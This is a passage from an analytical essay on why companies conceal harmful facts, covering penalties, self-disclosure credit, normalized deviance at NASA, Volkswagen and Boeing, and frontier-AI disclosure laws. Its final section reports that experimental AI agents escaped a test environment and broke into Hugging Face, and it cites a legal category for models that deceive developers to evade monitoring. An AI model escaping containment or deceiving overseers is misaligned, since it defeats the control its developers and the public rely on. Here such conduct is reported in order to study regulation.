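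Managers who fear prison may refuse worthwhile projects or flood regulators with trivial reports to protect themselves. This is a serious objection to punishing bad outcomes, because a careful manager can be unlucky. Polinsky and Shavell recommended punishing employees only if they fall below a set standard of care, while the company remains liable for all the harm it causes. The objection is weaker for concealment, because a manager can avoid liability by passing on what he or she knows, and the company can then go ahead if the regulator agrees.

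Capable people may also turn down senior jobs that carry a risk of prosecution, or demand more money to take them. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the extra pay was $1,000 on a wage of about $32,000, and the savings from fewer accidents easily covered it, but they chose those numbers to illustrate the argument. This problem is likely to be worst where the law is vague, because honest managers can't be sure they are complying. Forkner faced a possible sentence of decades in prison before a jury acquitted him. A duty that applies only to known facts would deter fewer honest people, but it would again give managers a reason to avoid learning those facts.

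Personal liability, like a heavy penalty on the company, can prolong concealment that has already begun. A manager who expects prison for confessing has reason to keep quiet indefinitely and to lie to investigators. By November 2026, after five years of trials in Braunschweig, prosecutors had 34 cases against people they suspected of giving false testimony there.

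## Self-disclosure credit: paying companies to report themselves

Fear of punishment can keep a company quiet long after it has discovered an offence. Self-disclosure credit counters this by reducing or waiving the penalty for a company that reports its own offence. For this to work, the company has to be willing to look for offences, and reporting one has to leave it better off than staying silent.

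### Why a company may prefer not to look

An American company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit at work for its benefit, even if they broke its rules. Lawyers call this strict liability because the company's own care is no defence. In 1994 the law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out, as Polinsky and Shavell summarize, that under this rule a company may choose not to monitor its employees if discovering and reporting their offences would make it liable.

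Monitoring discourages employees from committing offences, which lowers the company's fines. But it also produces reports, emails and witnesses that help the authorities prove the offences that still happen. Suppose employees commit ten offences a year, the authorities detect 10% of them and the fine is $10 million each, so the company expects to pay $10 million a year. A free monitoring programme would cut the offences to six, but its records would raise the chance of detection to 30%. Expected fines would rise to $18 million, so the company would be better off without the programme. Doubling the fine would widen the gap, with expected fines of $20 million without the programme and $36 million with it.

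If the programme cut the offences to three, expected fines would fall to $9 million and the company would adopt it. Arlen's effect is therefore strongest when monitoring reveals much more than it prevents. This is often the case with technical facts. A study that finds a chemical toxic gives the company something to report but doesn't make the chemical safer.

Chemical companies made a similar complaint before Arlen's article. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), some had told the agency that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their files for old studies and reporting them. The companies had an obvious interest in lower penalties, but the agency took the complaint seriously enough to offer an amnesty.

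The effect matters less when the company's leaders chose the offence. Volkswagen's supervisors, for example, knew about the emissions software without an audit. Arlen and Kraakman noted that strict liability works well if employees do as they are told, because a large enough fine then gives the company reason to tell them to obey the law.

### How large the discount must be

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the basic theory of self-reporting in 1994. In Polinsky and Shavell's version, the authorities charge a company that reports itself slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent (pF, the probability of detection times the fine). If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, a company that reports itself pays $99. Offenders then report, and deterrence hardly falls, because anyone considering the offence still expects to pay about $100. The authorities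 save the cost of finding the offender and proving the case, and they may learn of a toxic leak in time to contain it.

The discount must therefore be larger than 1 − p. For a penalty of $1 billion:

| Chance of detection if the company stays silent | Average cost of silence | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | more than 90% |
| 25% | $250 million | more than 75% |
| 50% | $500 million | more than 50% |

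The authorities rarely know a company's chance of being detected, so they usually offer every company similar terms. If the full penalty is $1 billion, a 50% discount won't persuade a company with a 10% chance of detection to report. A discount just over 90% will, but a company with a 50% chance of detection then pays less than $100 million instead of an expected $500 million. This cuts the second company's expected penalty, and so the deterrent, by about four-fifths.

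Leniency towards companies that cooperate only after the authorities catch them makes confession less attractive. If such a company can halve its $1 billion penalty, silence costs $50 million on average at a 10% chance of detection, so the discount for confessing has to exceed 95% to make confession cheaper. At a 50% chance, it has to exceed 75%.

Victims' claims are a bigger obstacle, because prosecutors can waive a fine but not what the company owes other people. Suppose a company would owe a $200 million fine and $300 million in claims if it were caught. Even if prosecutors waived the whole fine, reporting would cost $300 million. Staying silent would cost $50 million on average at a 10% chance of detection and $250 million at 50%, so reporting is cheaper only when the chance is above 60%.

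Arlen and Kraakman wanted companies to search for offences as well as report them. Companies that did both would pay a fine equal to the harm divided by p, the chance of punishment, and the rest would pay a much higher penalty. Suppose an offence does $20 million of harm, and monitoring and reporting raise the chance of punishment from 10% to 50%. A company that does both then faces a $40 million fine if punished, so it expects to pay $20 million.

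The higher penalty has to make it unprofitable either to skip monitoring or to conceal an offence. If monitoring costs $2 million, a company that skips it must expect to lose more than $22 million, so at a 10% chance of detection the penalty must be above $220 million. A company that has already found an offence is certain to pay $40 million if it reports, so to deter silence the penalty must exceed $400 million if the chance of detection is 10%, or $80 million if it is 50%. These thresholds give the same 90% and 50% discounts as the table. In 1997 Arlen and Kraakman judged that neither the federal sentencing guidelines nor state laws that kept companies' environmental audits confidential gave adequate incentives.

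### The American schemes in late 2026

The Department of Justice released its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy on 10 March 2026. It replaced a policy that the Criminal Division had run since 2016 and revised in May 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Antitrust cases remain under a separate programme.

US Justice Department prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports an offence, cooperates fully and promptly puts things right. Aggravating circumstances, such as severe harm, pervasive misconduct or previous offences, remove this guarantee, but prosecutors may still choose not to charge. National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes the policy as a firmer commitment than the earlier presumption against prosecution. Mondaq's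 *Department Of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that the company must still surrender its profits from the offence and compensate victims.

Even with no fine, reporting costs the company its gain, G. Staying silent costs it p(G + F) on average, where F is the fine on top of the returned gain, so reporting is cheaper only when p is above G/(G + F). Committing the offence breaks even at the same probability, so a fine too small to deter concealment is also too small to make the company report itself.

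A "near miss" company cooperates and puts things right but fails to qualify, because its report was not truly voluntary or the offence was too serious. According to Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*, it normally gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, has no compliance monitor and pays a fine 50% to 75% lower. Ignoring other costs, reporting for a 75% discount is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is above 25%. The department cut this discount in the new policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) describes a three-part structure in which other companies can get at most 50% off.

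Several conditions for self-disclosure credit are poorly suited to cases of hidden technical facts. The company must report to the Justice Department before the department knows of the offence and before discovery is imminent. A manufacturer that reports only to its safety regulator generally does not qualify, though prosecutors can make an exception for a report made in good faith.

The company must also have had no earlier obligation to report. National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026) describes this as an obligation to the Justice Department, while Mondaq refers to any existing obligation to disclose. The difference matters because concealment, as defined here, always breaches a duty to tell somebody. On the broader reading, a company could get no credit for revealing a chemical hazard it already had to report to the Environmental Protection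 Agency, or a safety incident of the kind California requires AI developers to report.

The department declined to prosecute Balt, a medical device maker, on 17 March 2026 in the first case under the policy. An internal investigation had found that the company bribed a doctor at a French hospital to win sales. Campus Eye Management, an optometry group, later became the first health-care company to avoid charges, according to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*.

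Ballard Spahr, the law firm behind the more sceptical Mondaq article, saw no significant new incentives and warned that disclosure still carries considerable risk. Prosecutors have since extended the approach. Under a memo, the Justice Department's new Fraud Division must follow the department-wide policies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. In October 2026 the Justice Department and the health department began a self-disclosure pilot for civil fraud against government health programmes. Companies that report themselves may pay less than half the usual penalties (Appel, 2026, *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations*).

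### Antitrust leniency and Europe

The Antitrust Division's leniency programme, which took its modern form in 1993, gives immunity only to the first cartel member to confess. It also deals with two weaknesses of the general policy. The general policy protects only companies, so the managers who must approve a confession still risk prison, whereas under the leniency programme employees who cooperate can escape prosecution along with the company. Federal law also lets a successful applicant that helps the victims pay them their actual losses instead of triple that amount.

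The European Commission's 2006 leniency notice likewise offers full immunity to the first company that provides the decisive evidence of a cartel. The next company to add significant evidence can get 30% to 50% off its fine, the one after that 20% to 30%, and any others up to 20%.

European countries set their own terms for other corporate offences. Under 2025 guidance from Britain's Serious Fraud Office, companies that report promptly and cooperate fully can normally expect to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement instead of facing trial. French financial prosecutors' 2023 guidelines allowed up to 50% off the punitive part of a fine for voluntary disclosure, which on its own makes reporting worthwhile only when the chance of detection is above 50%. Auriol and colleagues reviewed 50 European cases and found sanctions less predictable for bribery and money laundering than for competition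 offences, so a company deciding whether to report bribery has less idea what penalty to expect.

### What credit Boeing received

When the Justice Department announced its 2021 agreement with Boeing over the 737 MAX, it cited the company's failure to disclose the offence voluntarily and promptly. It also said that Boeing began to cooperate only after the first six months of the investigation.

If Boeing's 2021 fine of $243.6 million was the bottom of the sentencing range, a "near miss" discount under the 2026 policy would have reduced it to between $61 million and $122 million. The largest saving, about $183 million, is less than 1% of the $20 billion that the crashes cost the company. Boeing might not have qualified for more lenient treatment, because 346 deaths would almost certainly count as severe harm.

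In 2025 Boeing obtained a non-prosecution agreement and avoided an independent monitor, two benefits that the department now offers to "near miss" companies. Boeing eventually paid what the department called the maximum fine, but another company could conclude that negotiating after exposure brings some of the rewards of reporting itself.

Self-disclosure credit would have been most valuable before the first crash, when a confession could have saved lives. But Boeing's main reason for silence then was the cost of simulator training and the orders it might lose. Prosecutors can waive a fine, but that would not have removed these commercial losses.

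### What the chemical amnesty achieved

The Environmental Protection Agency's 1991 amnesty offered a very large discount to companies that reported themselves. Companies had three months to sign up and, originally, until 29 October to search their files and hand over studies they should have reported. Each company paid $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, the agency gave up its other claims over the late reporting of those studies.

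The terms were lenient, but each company had to accept that every late study was a violation, give up its right to a hearing and agree that the violations would count against it if it offended again. A responsible official had to certify that the final report was accurate. The agency warned that it would pursue companies that stayed out, and participants that omitted a reportable study faced the usual penalties.

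Those usual penalties were far higher. In a separate settlement, a company called HP submitted nine hazard reports, each of which could otherwise have led to a million-dollar enforcement action, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. A $6,000 charge is 99.4% less than a $1 million penalty, so reporting was cheaper on average than hiding a study if the chance of detection was above 0.6%. Because total charges were capped, a company paid nothing for late animal studies beyond the 167th.

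The 11,000 reports that Shapira and Zingales describe are strong evidence that companies reveal hidden information when disclosure costs them little, but they don't show that amnesties deter concealment. A company that had withheld a study for a decade could clear its record by paying less than the study had probably cost. The agency was sensible to call the programme a one-time offer, because companies that expect another amnesty have less reason to report on time.

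DuPont evidently did not use the amnesty to report its tap-water and fetal findings on PFOA, since in 2004 the agency accused it of withholding them. The agency's charge for reporting a study of human effects under the amnesty would have been trivial. But the amnesty settled only the agency's claims under the reporting law, and nearly all of what DuPont eventually paid resulted from its neighbours' lawsuits.

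### Why leniency needs independent detection

Most research on leniency is about cartels. A review by Auriol and colleagues concluded that leniency programmes generally make collusion harder, but it also described exceptions. In a model by Harrington and Chang, leniency shortens the life of unstable cartels but can lengthen that of stable ones, because an authority with limited staff does less of its own investigating in those markets.

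The number of confessions is a poor measure of whether self-disclosure credit works. It can rise because more offenders confess or because there are more offences, and it can fall because companies obey the law or because they no longer fear detection. Auriol and colleagues predicted that leniency applications would decline as authorities came to rely on them, and reported that the data supported this. Successful deterrence could also produce a decline, so the trend alone does not show which explanation is right.

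Their theoretical argument is stronger. A company confesses because it fears that the authorities will find out anyway. Suppose it can earn a 75% discount on a $1 billion penalty, so that reporting costs $250 million. At a 30% chance of detection, silence costs $300 million on average, so the company reports. If the authorities respond to many confessions by cutting inspections, and the chance falls to 20%, silence costs $200 million on average and the company stays silent. Fewer inspections would also give companies less reason to monitor their employees. Auriol and colleagues therefore treat leniency as a complement to independent investigation, not a substitute for it.

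American chemical regulation offers some support. According to its record of the HP case, the agency brought the action over the company's chemical exports, then changed its penalty policy so that it could punish similar violations in future. The industry's trade association responded by asking for a joint programme, through which companies disclosed more than 10,000 violations of the export rules. The case and the policy change came too close together to separate their effects, but the companies disclosed these violations only after the threat of penalties had become real.

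Leniency also makes penalties more predictable. Matthew Galeotti, who formerly ran the Criminal Division, defended this predictability as essential, because lawyers cannot advise a company to confess unless they can tell it what to expect. But a company can use the same information before it offends, and its best plan may be to conceal while the risk of detection seems low and report when that risk rises.

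The policy's treatment of whistleblowers makes this plan easier. If an employee complains both internally and to the Justice Department, the company can still avoid prosecution by reporting within 120 days of the internal complaint. Suppose concealment earns $100 million, and a company that is caught must return that gain and pay a $400 million fine. There is a 25% chance that an employee will complain and expose the company, and a 5% chance that the authorities will find out without warning. Without leniency, the company expects to lose 30% of $500 million, or $150 million, which is more than it gains, so it discloses from the start. If it can answer an employee's complaint with a timely report, it returns only the $100 million in that case. Its expected loss falls to $50 million, which is less than it gains, so it conceals.

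The example assumes that prosecutors cannot tell a company that has just discovered an offence from one that has known for years. If they can, they may refuse leniency because the company did not report promptly. Individuals can still be prosecuted either way. The 120-day rule also gives honest managers time to investigate a complaint properly.

### The lone concealer

A cartel member's rivals know the secret, and any of them may confess first. Suppose the authorities have a 10% chance of uncovering a five-company cartel on their own, and each member thinks each rival has an independent 15% chance of confessing. The chance of exposure rises to about 53%, so halving the penalty is enough to make confession worthwhile. Every member can make the same calculation, which gives each a further reason to confess quickly.

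Leniency exposed the emissions collusion that Ale-Chilet and colleagues studied. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, but Daimler, the third carmaker involved, paid nothing because it had told the Commission about the arrangement. However, Auriol and colleagues warned that fining the first company to confess much less than its rivals gives it a competitive advantage and may make the market more concentrated.

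A company hiding its own laboratory results has no such rival. DuPont's chance of exposure depended on employees, neighbours and regulators, and in the 1980s it was probably far too low for a 50% or 75% penalty discount to have changed the company's decision.

Employees can partly take the rival's place if the law rewards them for reporting, since the company then has to reach the authorities first. The 120-day rule removes much of that urgency, because the company can still qualify for leniency after an employee has reported. A shorter period would restore some of the pressure but leave the company less time to check whether a technical complaint is right, which may require new tests.

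## Organizational pressure and normalized deviance: when nobody does the calculation

Self-disclosure credit can influence a company only if someone there knows it has something to disclose. Fines and prison sentences also work on people who recognize an offence and weigh the gain from hiding it against the expected penalty. But a harmful fact can stay hidden for years without anyone weighing the two, because the people who know it no longer see it as a problem or are afraid to tell their superiors. If most concealment happens this way, raising p or F will deter less of it than the inequality G > pF implies.

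The best-known account of the process concerns a government agency, which had no profits to protect and no fine to fear.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber-like O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission found that O-rings had been coming back damaged for years. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor objected that cold weather might affect the rings, but NASA's managers went ahead. The commission's report suggested that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had broken rules and knowingly taken a chance.

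The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch as a case of misconduct, but changed her mind in the thirteenth month, as she describes in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). She had examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that the actions complied with NASA's rules. For example, a manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which the commission took to mean that he had ignored a ban on flying. But a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had completed that review.

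Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages, and found the same sequence repeated launch after launch. Engineers found O-ring damage after a flight, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard for tolerable damage, and the next safe flight made that decision a precedent. When worse damage appeared, engineers judged it against what they had already accepted and raised the limit again. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

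Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards. One of the two conditions she identified as sustaining it was constant pressure over money and time. NASA had to launch often to secure its budget, and both engineers and managers had learned to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety. A booster manager told her he spent far more time on parachute problems than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas eroded rings had no serious economic consequences.

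She called the other condition structural secrecy, meaning that the organization's own procedures hid how serious the problem was. Thick packages of engineering charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Outside safety regulators visited infrequently and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers had already defined as serious. Even the word "catastrophe," which contractor engineer Roger Boisjoly used in a 1985 warning memo, had lost its force because it was an official category that applied to more than 700 shuttle parts.

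Vaughan concluded that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. Boisjoly, who had objected most strongly to the launch, disagreed when he read her draft and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because seven of the 15 working engineers on the call that night opposed the launch, so some of them did see the danger. None of the others who read the draft contested her interpretation, but most of them had reason to welcome an account that cleared them of wrongdoing. Her strongest evidence is the charts that engineers drew up before the accident, when they had no disaster to excuse.

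### Normalized deviance, wilful blindness and calculation

Four different states of mind can leave a regulator uninformed, and a larger penalty would probably affect each of them differently.

| | What the decision-makers believe | What they do with the evidence | Likely effect of a larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated concealment | The fact is damaging and they have a duty to report it | Keep it from outsiders | Disclosure, if pF exceeds G |
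| Choosing to save time | The risk is real but worth taking | Record it and go ahead | More caution |
| Wilful blindness | The fact is probably true | Avoid confirming it | Either an inquiry or more careful avoidance |
| Normalized deviance | The risk is acceptable | Discuss it openly and file it | Little, until something shakes the belief |

Normalized deviance can lead to concealment, though it is not itself concealment in the sense used here, which requires knowledge. Once people have accepted a hazard as normal, they may not think to report it. If they later discover that an accepted practice broke the law, they have years of violations to explain and a strong reason to keep quiet. Vaughan thought her concept helped to explain real misconduct, because people can lose sight of the harm done by conduct that is normal where they work.

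How people treat their records can help show whether they knew they were doing wrong. NASA's engineers wrote down their decisions and signed them. In contrast, destroyed documents and rehearsed answers suggest that the people involved knew.

### Volkswagen: targets that engineers could not meet honestly

Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue*, part of its 2016 annual report, traces the scandal to a 2005 decision to promote diesel cars heavily in the United States. According to the company, a group of people below the management board altered the engine software to reconcile the American emissions limit with the project's targets for performance, schedule and budget. Volkswagen had an interest in saying that the software decision was made below the board, but the rest of its account fits what it admitted in the American criminal case.

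The engineers apparently felt unable to say that the target was out of reach. A report on the company's internal inquiry described a "culture of collective secrecy" in the diesel department, where almost everyone knew of the cheating, according to Digital Trends. Telling management that something could not be done "was not acceptable". *Toxic governance*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, reports that in a separate affair engineers admitted fabricating carbon-dioxide and fuel-consumption figures and blamed "unreasonable demands" by the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. Engineers facing dismissal have a reason to blame their boss, but the two accounts describe similar pressure.

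Pay reinforced the pressure. Armour's second post for the University of Oxford notes that only €2 million of the €16 million Winterkorn earned in 2014 was fixed. The rest depended on measures such as operating profit and sales growth. The supervisory board, which was supposed to watch the managers, had similar incentives. Its chairman earned €1.5 million, of which €200,000 was fixed, and the variable part rose with dividends. Growth also suited the controlling shareholders and the employees' representatives, who together held most of the seats and did not bear the cost of the pollution.

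Armour, in his first post for the University of Oxford, thought it highly implausible that top management had deliberately decided to cheat, and much more plausible that a chief executive had heard a rumour and left it alone. On that account, engineers cheat because they fear missing the target, and their superiors have financial reasons not to ask how they met it. However, a chief executive who leaves a rumour alone because an inquiry would cost more is still weighing costs against probabilities. This makes the case one of wilful blindness at the top, closer to Becker's model than to Vaughan's.

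Normalized deviance only partly explains the conduct of Volkswagen's lower-ranking employees. By 2012, when the illegal software seemed to be damaging the exhaust system, engineers were treating it as one more component to refine, but they knew it had to stay secret. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports an allegation that two managers encouraged further concealment after engineers explained the software to them in July 2012. Volkswagen also agreed to plead guilty to obstructing justice by destroying documents.

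Some managers did estimate the penalty, though late and badly. Volkswagen's annual report says that when the company confessed in September 2015, the board members dealing with the matter expected recalls, repairs and fines on the scale of other carmakers' past cases, and considered the cost controllable.

The company's product safety committee, which brought together staff from development, quality assurance, sales, legal affairs and other departments, is harder to classify. In 2014, after Volkswagen's own tests confirmed the high on-road emissions, the committee approved a recalibration of the engines. Volkswagen says it has found no sign that the committee told the people preparing that year's accounts about illegal software, and says those people thought the problem could be solved with comparatively little effort. This resembles the shrinking reports at NASA, but employees who knew the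 truth may have deliberately kept it from the committee.

### Boeing: a promise made before the tests

Boeing had promised customers that 737 pilots would need no simulator training for the MAX, and would owe Southwest Airlines a rebate if they did. Any finding that pilots needed more training would therefore have been unwelcome. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

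Boeing's handling of the ten-second simulator result for MCAS looks most like Vaughan's account. Employees recorded the result repeatedly, but none seems to have treated it as a reason to change the design. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design still relied on one sensor when the aircraft entered service. Boeing had these warnings on file but kept assuming that pilots would react in time.

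The pilots' messages are more ambiguous. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, told a colleague that MCAS was behaving badly in a simulator and that he had therefore lied to regulators without knowing it. If the message means what it appears to, he knew from that day that what he had told them was false. Boeing accepted this account when it settled with prosecutors, but Forkner disputed it and a jury acquitted him. In other messages, which Boeing released in 2020, employees mocked the aircraft's design and the regulator. These employees had noticed problems, so their messages fit poorly with the idea that everyone had come to see them as normal.

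The US Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached its 2021 settlement, which suggests that pressure inside a company can persist despite the threat of prosecution. An economist would reply that Boeing may have doubted the threat.

### What research on sanctions has found

Yeager notes that individual conscience often has limited influence in complex organizations. Preventing misconduct there therefore depends more on the law than preventing ordinary crime does, but the same complexity makes legal control harder.

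*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how well such deterrence works, ranging from laboratory experiments and surveys about hypothetical choices to analyses of official records. Nearly half of the results concerned environmental offences. The table shows some of the review's average correlations between legal measures and compliance, all from studies that compared people or companies at one point in time. A positive number means less offending.

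| Measure | Whose behaviour | Results pooled | Average correlation | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.06 | No |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | Yes |
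| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | Yes |

A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in offending. Simpson and colleagues calculated 25 averages, of which 16 pointed towards deterrence. Only four were statistically significant, and none of them was for punitive sanctions alone. The fourth significant result came from eight comparisons between groups of companies under different regulatory policies. It was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but the 18 correlations for the same kind of measure pointed slightly the other way.

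Simpson and colleagues could compare experiments with non-experimental research in two groups of studies, and in both, the experiments showed weaker deterrent effects. Studies in which people reported their own conduct or intentions usually showed stronger effects than those based on official records. Managers may therefore be deterred less by the threat of punishment than they say they would be.

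*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), a follow-up analysis of 58 studies, reached similar conclusions. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, but its effect was inconsistent, whereas combinations of measures deterred them consistently.

These results fit the view that many offenders are not calculating, but they do not establish it. A manager who weighs G against pF will also ignore a sanction that is small or unlikely, and Simpson and colleagues noted that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection and mild punishment. Official records can also mislead, because tougher enforcement that uncovers more offences can appear to have caused them. The success of combined measures may mean that some people in a company respond to fines while others need an inspector to point out the problem. However, the evidence for that success rests on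 only a few studies, which could not show whether the measures or the good behaviour came first.

### The economists' reply

Even if nobody on the factory floor compares G with pF, somebody chose the targets, the bonuses and the rules about who reports to whom. Suppose a harder target earns a company an extra profit A, but raises by d the chance that employees will break a rule and hide it. The company gains from setting the harder target when

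A > d × pF

Suppose the target would earn the company $50 million and raise the chance of a hidden violation from 2% to 10%, so d is 8 percentage points. With a 10% chance of detection and a $5 billion penalty, the expected cost is 8% of $500 million, or $40 million, and the company sets the target. If the chance of detection doubles to 20%, the expected cost rises to $80 million, and the company would make more money with an easier target. The easier target makes a violation less likely even if the engineers have never heard of the penalty.

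Volkswagen's pay formulas support this argument, since they could have been designed differently. If shareholders had expected to pay for illegal pollution, they would have had reason to reward sales growth less generously.

The weak point is d, because the people who set targets have to recognize that pressure produces violations, and subordinates who are afraid to report bad news will not tell them. A board that believes d is zero will set the harder target however large the penalty is. The board also has little incentive to find out, since the law can make an internal investigation costly. Penalties can still affect organizational pressure this way, but only slowly, and they work best after directors have learned from a scandal elsewhere what their own targets may be causing.

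### Remedies, and a case that separates the two views

If managers calculate the risks of hiding a fact, the obvious remedies are better detection, larger penalties and personal liability. If deviance has become normal, the remedies have to change what information people see and what happens to them when they report a problem. A company could compare each new exception with the original design limit instead of the last exception, and give outside reviewers the raw test results as well as a summary. It could also test whether a target is achievable before promising it to customers, and protect the careers of engineers who report that it is not.

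Vaughan argued that dismissing the people responsible would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same forces. In 1996, when budget pressure was returning and few of the leaders from 1986 remained, she predicted another disaster. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth. One accident in such a dangerous activity is limited evidence that replacing managers is not enough.

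Signed certificates for technical reports are also less useful against normalized deviance than against deliberate lies. NASA's reviewers at every level believed the readiness documents they signed.

Armour would combine the two approaches. He recommended making directors personally liable, without insurance cover, if they neglect to supervise compliance. He also wanted companies to look more closely at how they select, train, pay and supervise programmers, because a small group of technical staff had affected 11 million cars.

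The two views lead to different expectations in the Mitsubishi case. *Fumigating the Criminal Bug* (Nelson, 2016) points out that Mitsubishi admitted in 2016 to 25 years of cheating on emissions standards, although a similar scandal had almost destroyed it 15 years earlier. A company that calculates should have become far more careful after the first scandal, while a company in which cheating had become routine would carry on, as Mitsubishi did. However, the managers might still have calculated that nobody would catch them at this particular practice.

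American workplace safety provides a more systematic test. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines those with hazards. If managers respond to the expected penalty, larger fines should improve safety more than small ones. If they have overlooked the hazard, any fine that draws their attention to it should work about equally well. Scholz reports that safety improved after inspections that led to penalties, but the size of the penalty had little effect. He and Wayne Gray suggested that busy managers overlook risks until an inspector makes them look, and then fix them to avoid the cost of accidents.

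The two views also lead to different policies. Scholz observed that mid-sized workplaces generally have the most preventable safety problems. Liability heavy enough to correct them would make better-run companies spend too much on safety, so he thought it might be more efficient to send inspectors to the places most prone to error.

An economist can instead explain the OSHA result by arguing that even a small first fine may raise a manager's estimate of p, because he learns that inspections are more likely than he thought. The fines were also tiny, so the finding is weak evidence about penalties in the billions. Scholz himself thought that cooperative enforcement needs a few very large penalties in reserve for companies that take advantage of it.

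The finding is also a poor guide to facts that are profitable to hide. Accidents cost a factory money, so its managers can gain from learning about a hazard. DuPont's managers already had the tap-water results in 1984, but the plant kept releasing PFOA, and most of the harm fell on its neighbours. When a company's secret harms other people, drawing managers' attention to it will do little unless the expected penalty also outweighs the gain.

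## What AI developers must disclose, and the price of withholding it

Until 2025, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly decided for themselves what to disclose about their models' dangers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made some of these disclosures mandatory. The American fines for breaking the new laws are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue, and the biggest case so far over an AI developer's candour relies on older laws.

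### What the laws require

California's SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers, SB 315.

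| Law | What a large developer must disclose | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its framework for measuring and limiting catastrophic risks | The public | Within 30 days of an important change |
| SB 53 | Summaries of its risk assessments for a new model | The public | By the day of release |
| SB 53 | Summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses |
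| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | An incident that puts lives in imminent danger | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | New York State | 72 hours after identifying it |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |

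A voluntary European code of practice turns "undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a developer must report only four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes to pass and causes harm, which means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage;
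- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents, programs that pursue a task with little human direction, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category might have applied, but the break-in happened during a test of hacking ability. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI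 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Because of this gap, a developer that kept quiet about a similar attack might break no reporting duty under SB 53, even if the victims would want to know. The duty to publish risk assessments might not fill the gap, because it applies when a company makes a model available to outsiders, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

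### The caps beside the companies' revenue

A violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The penalty applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements about risk, and a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. Only the state Attorney General can sue for it.

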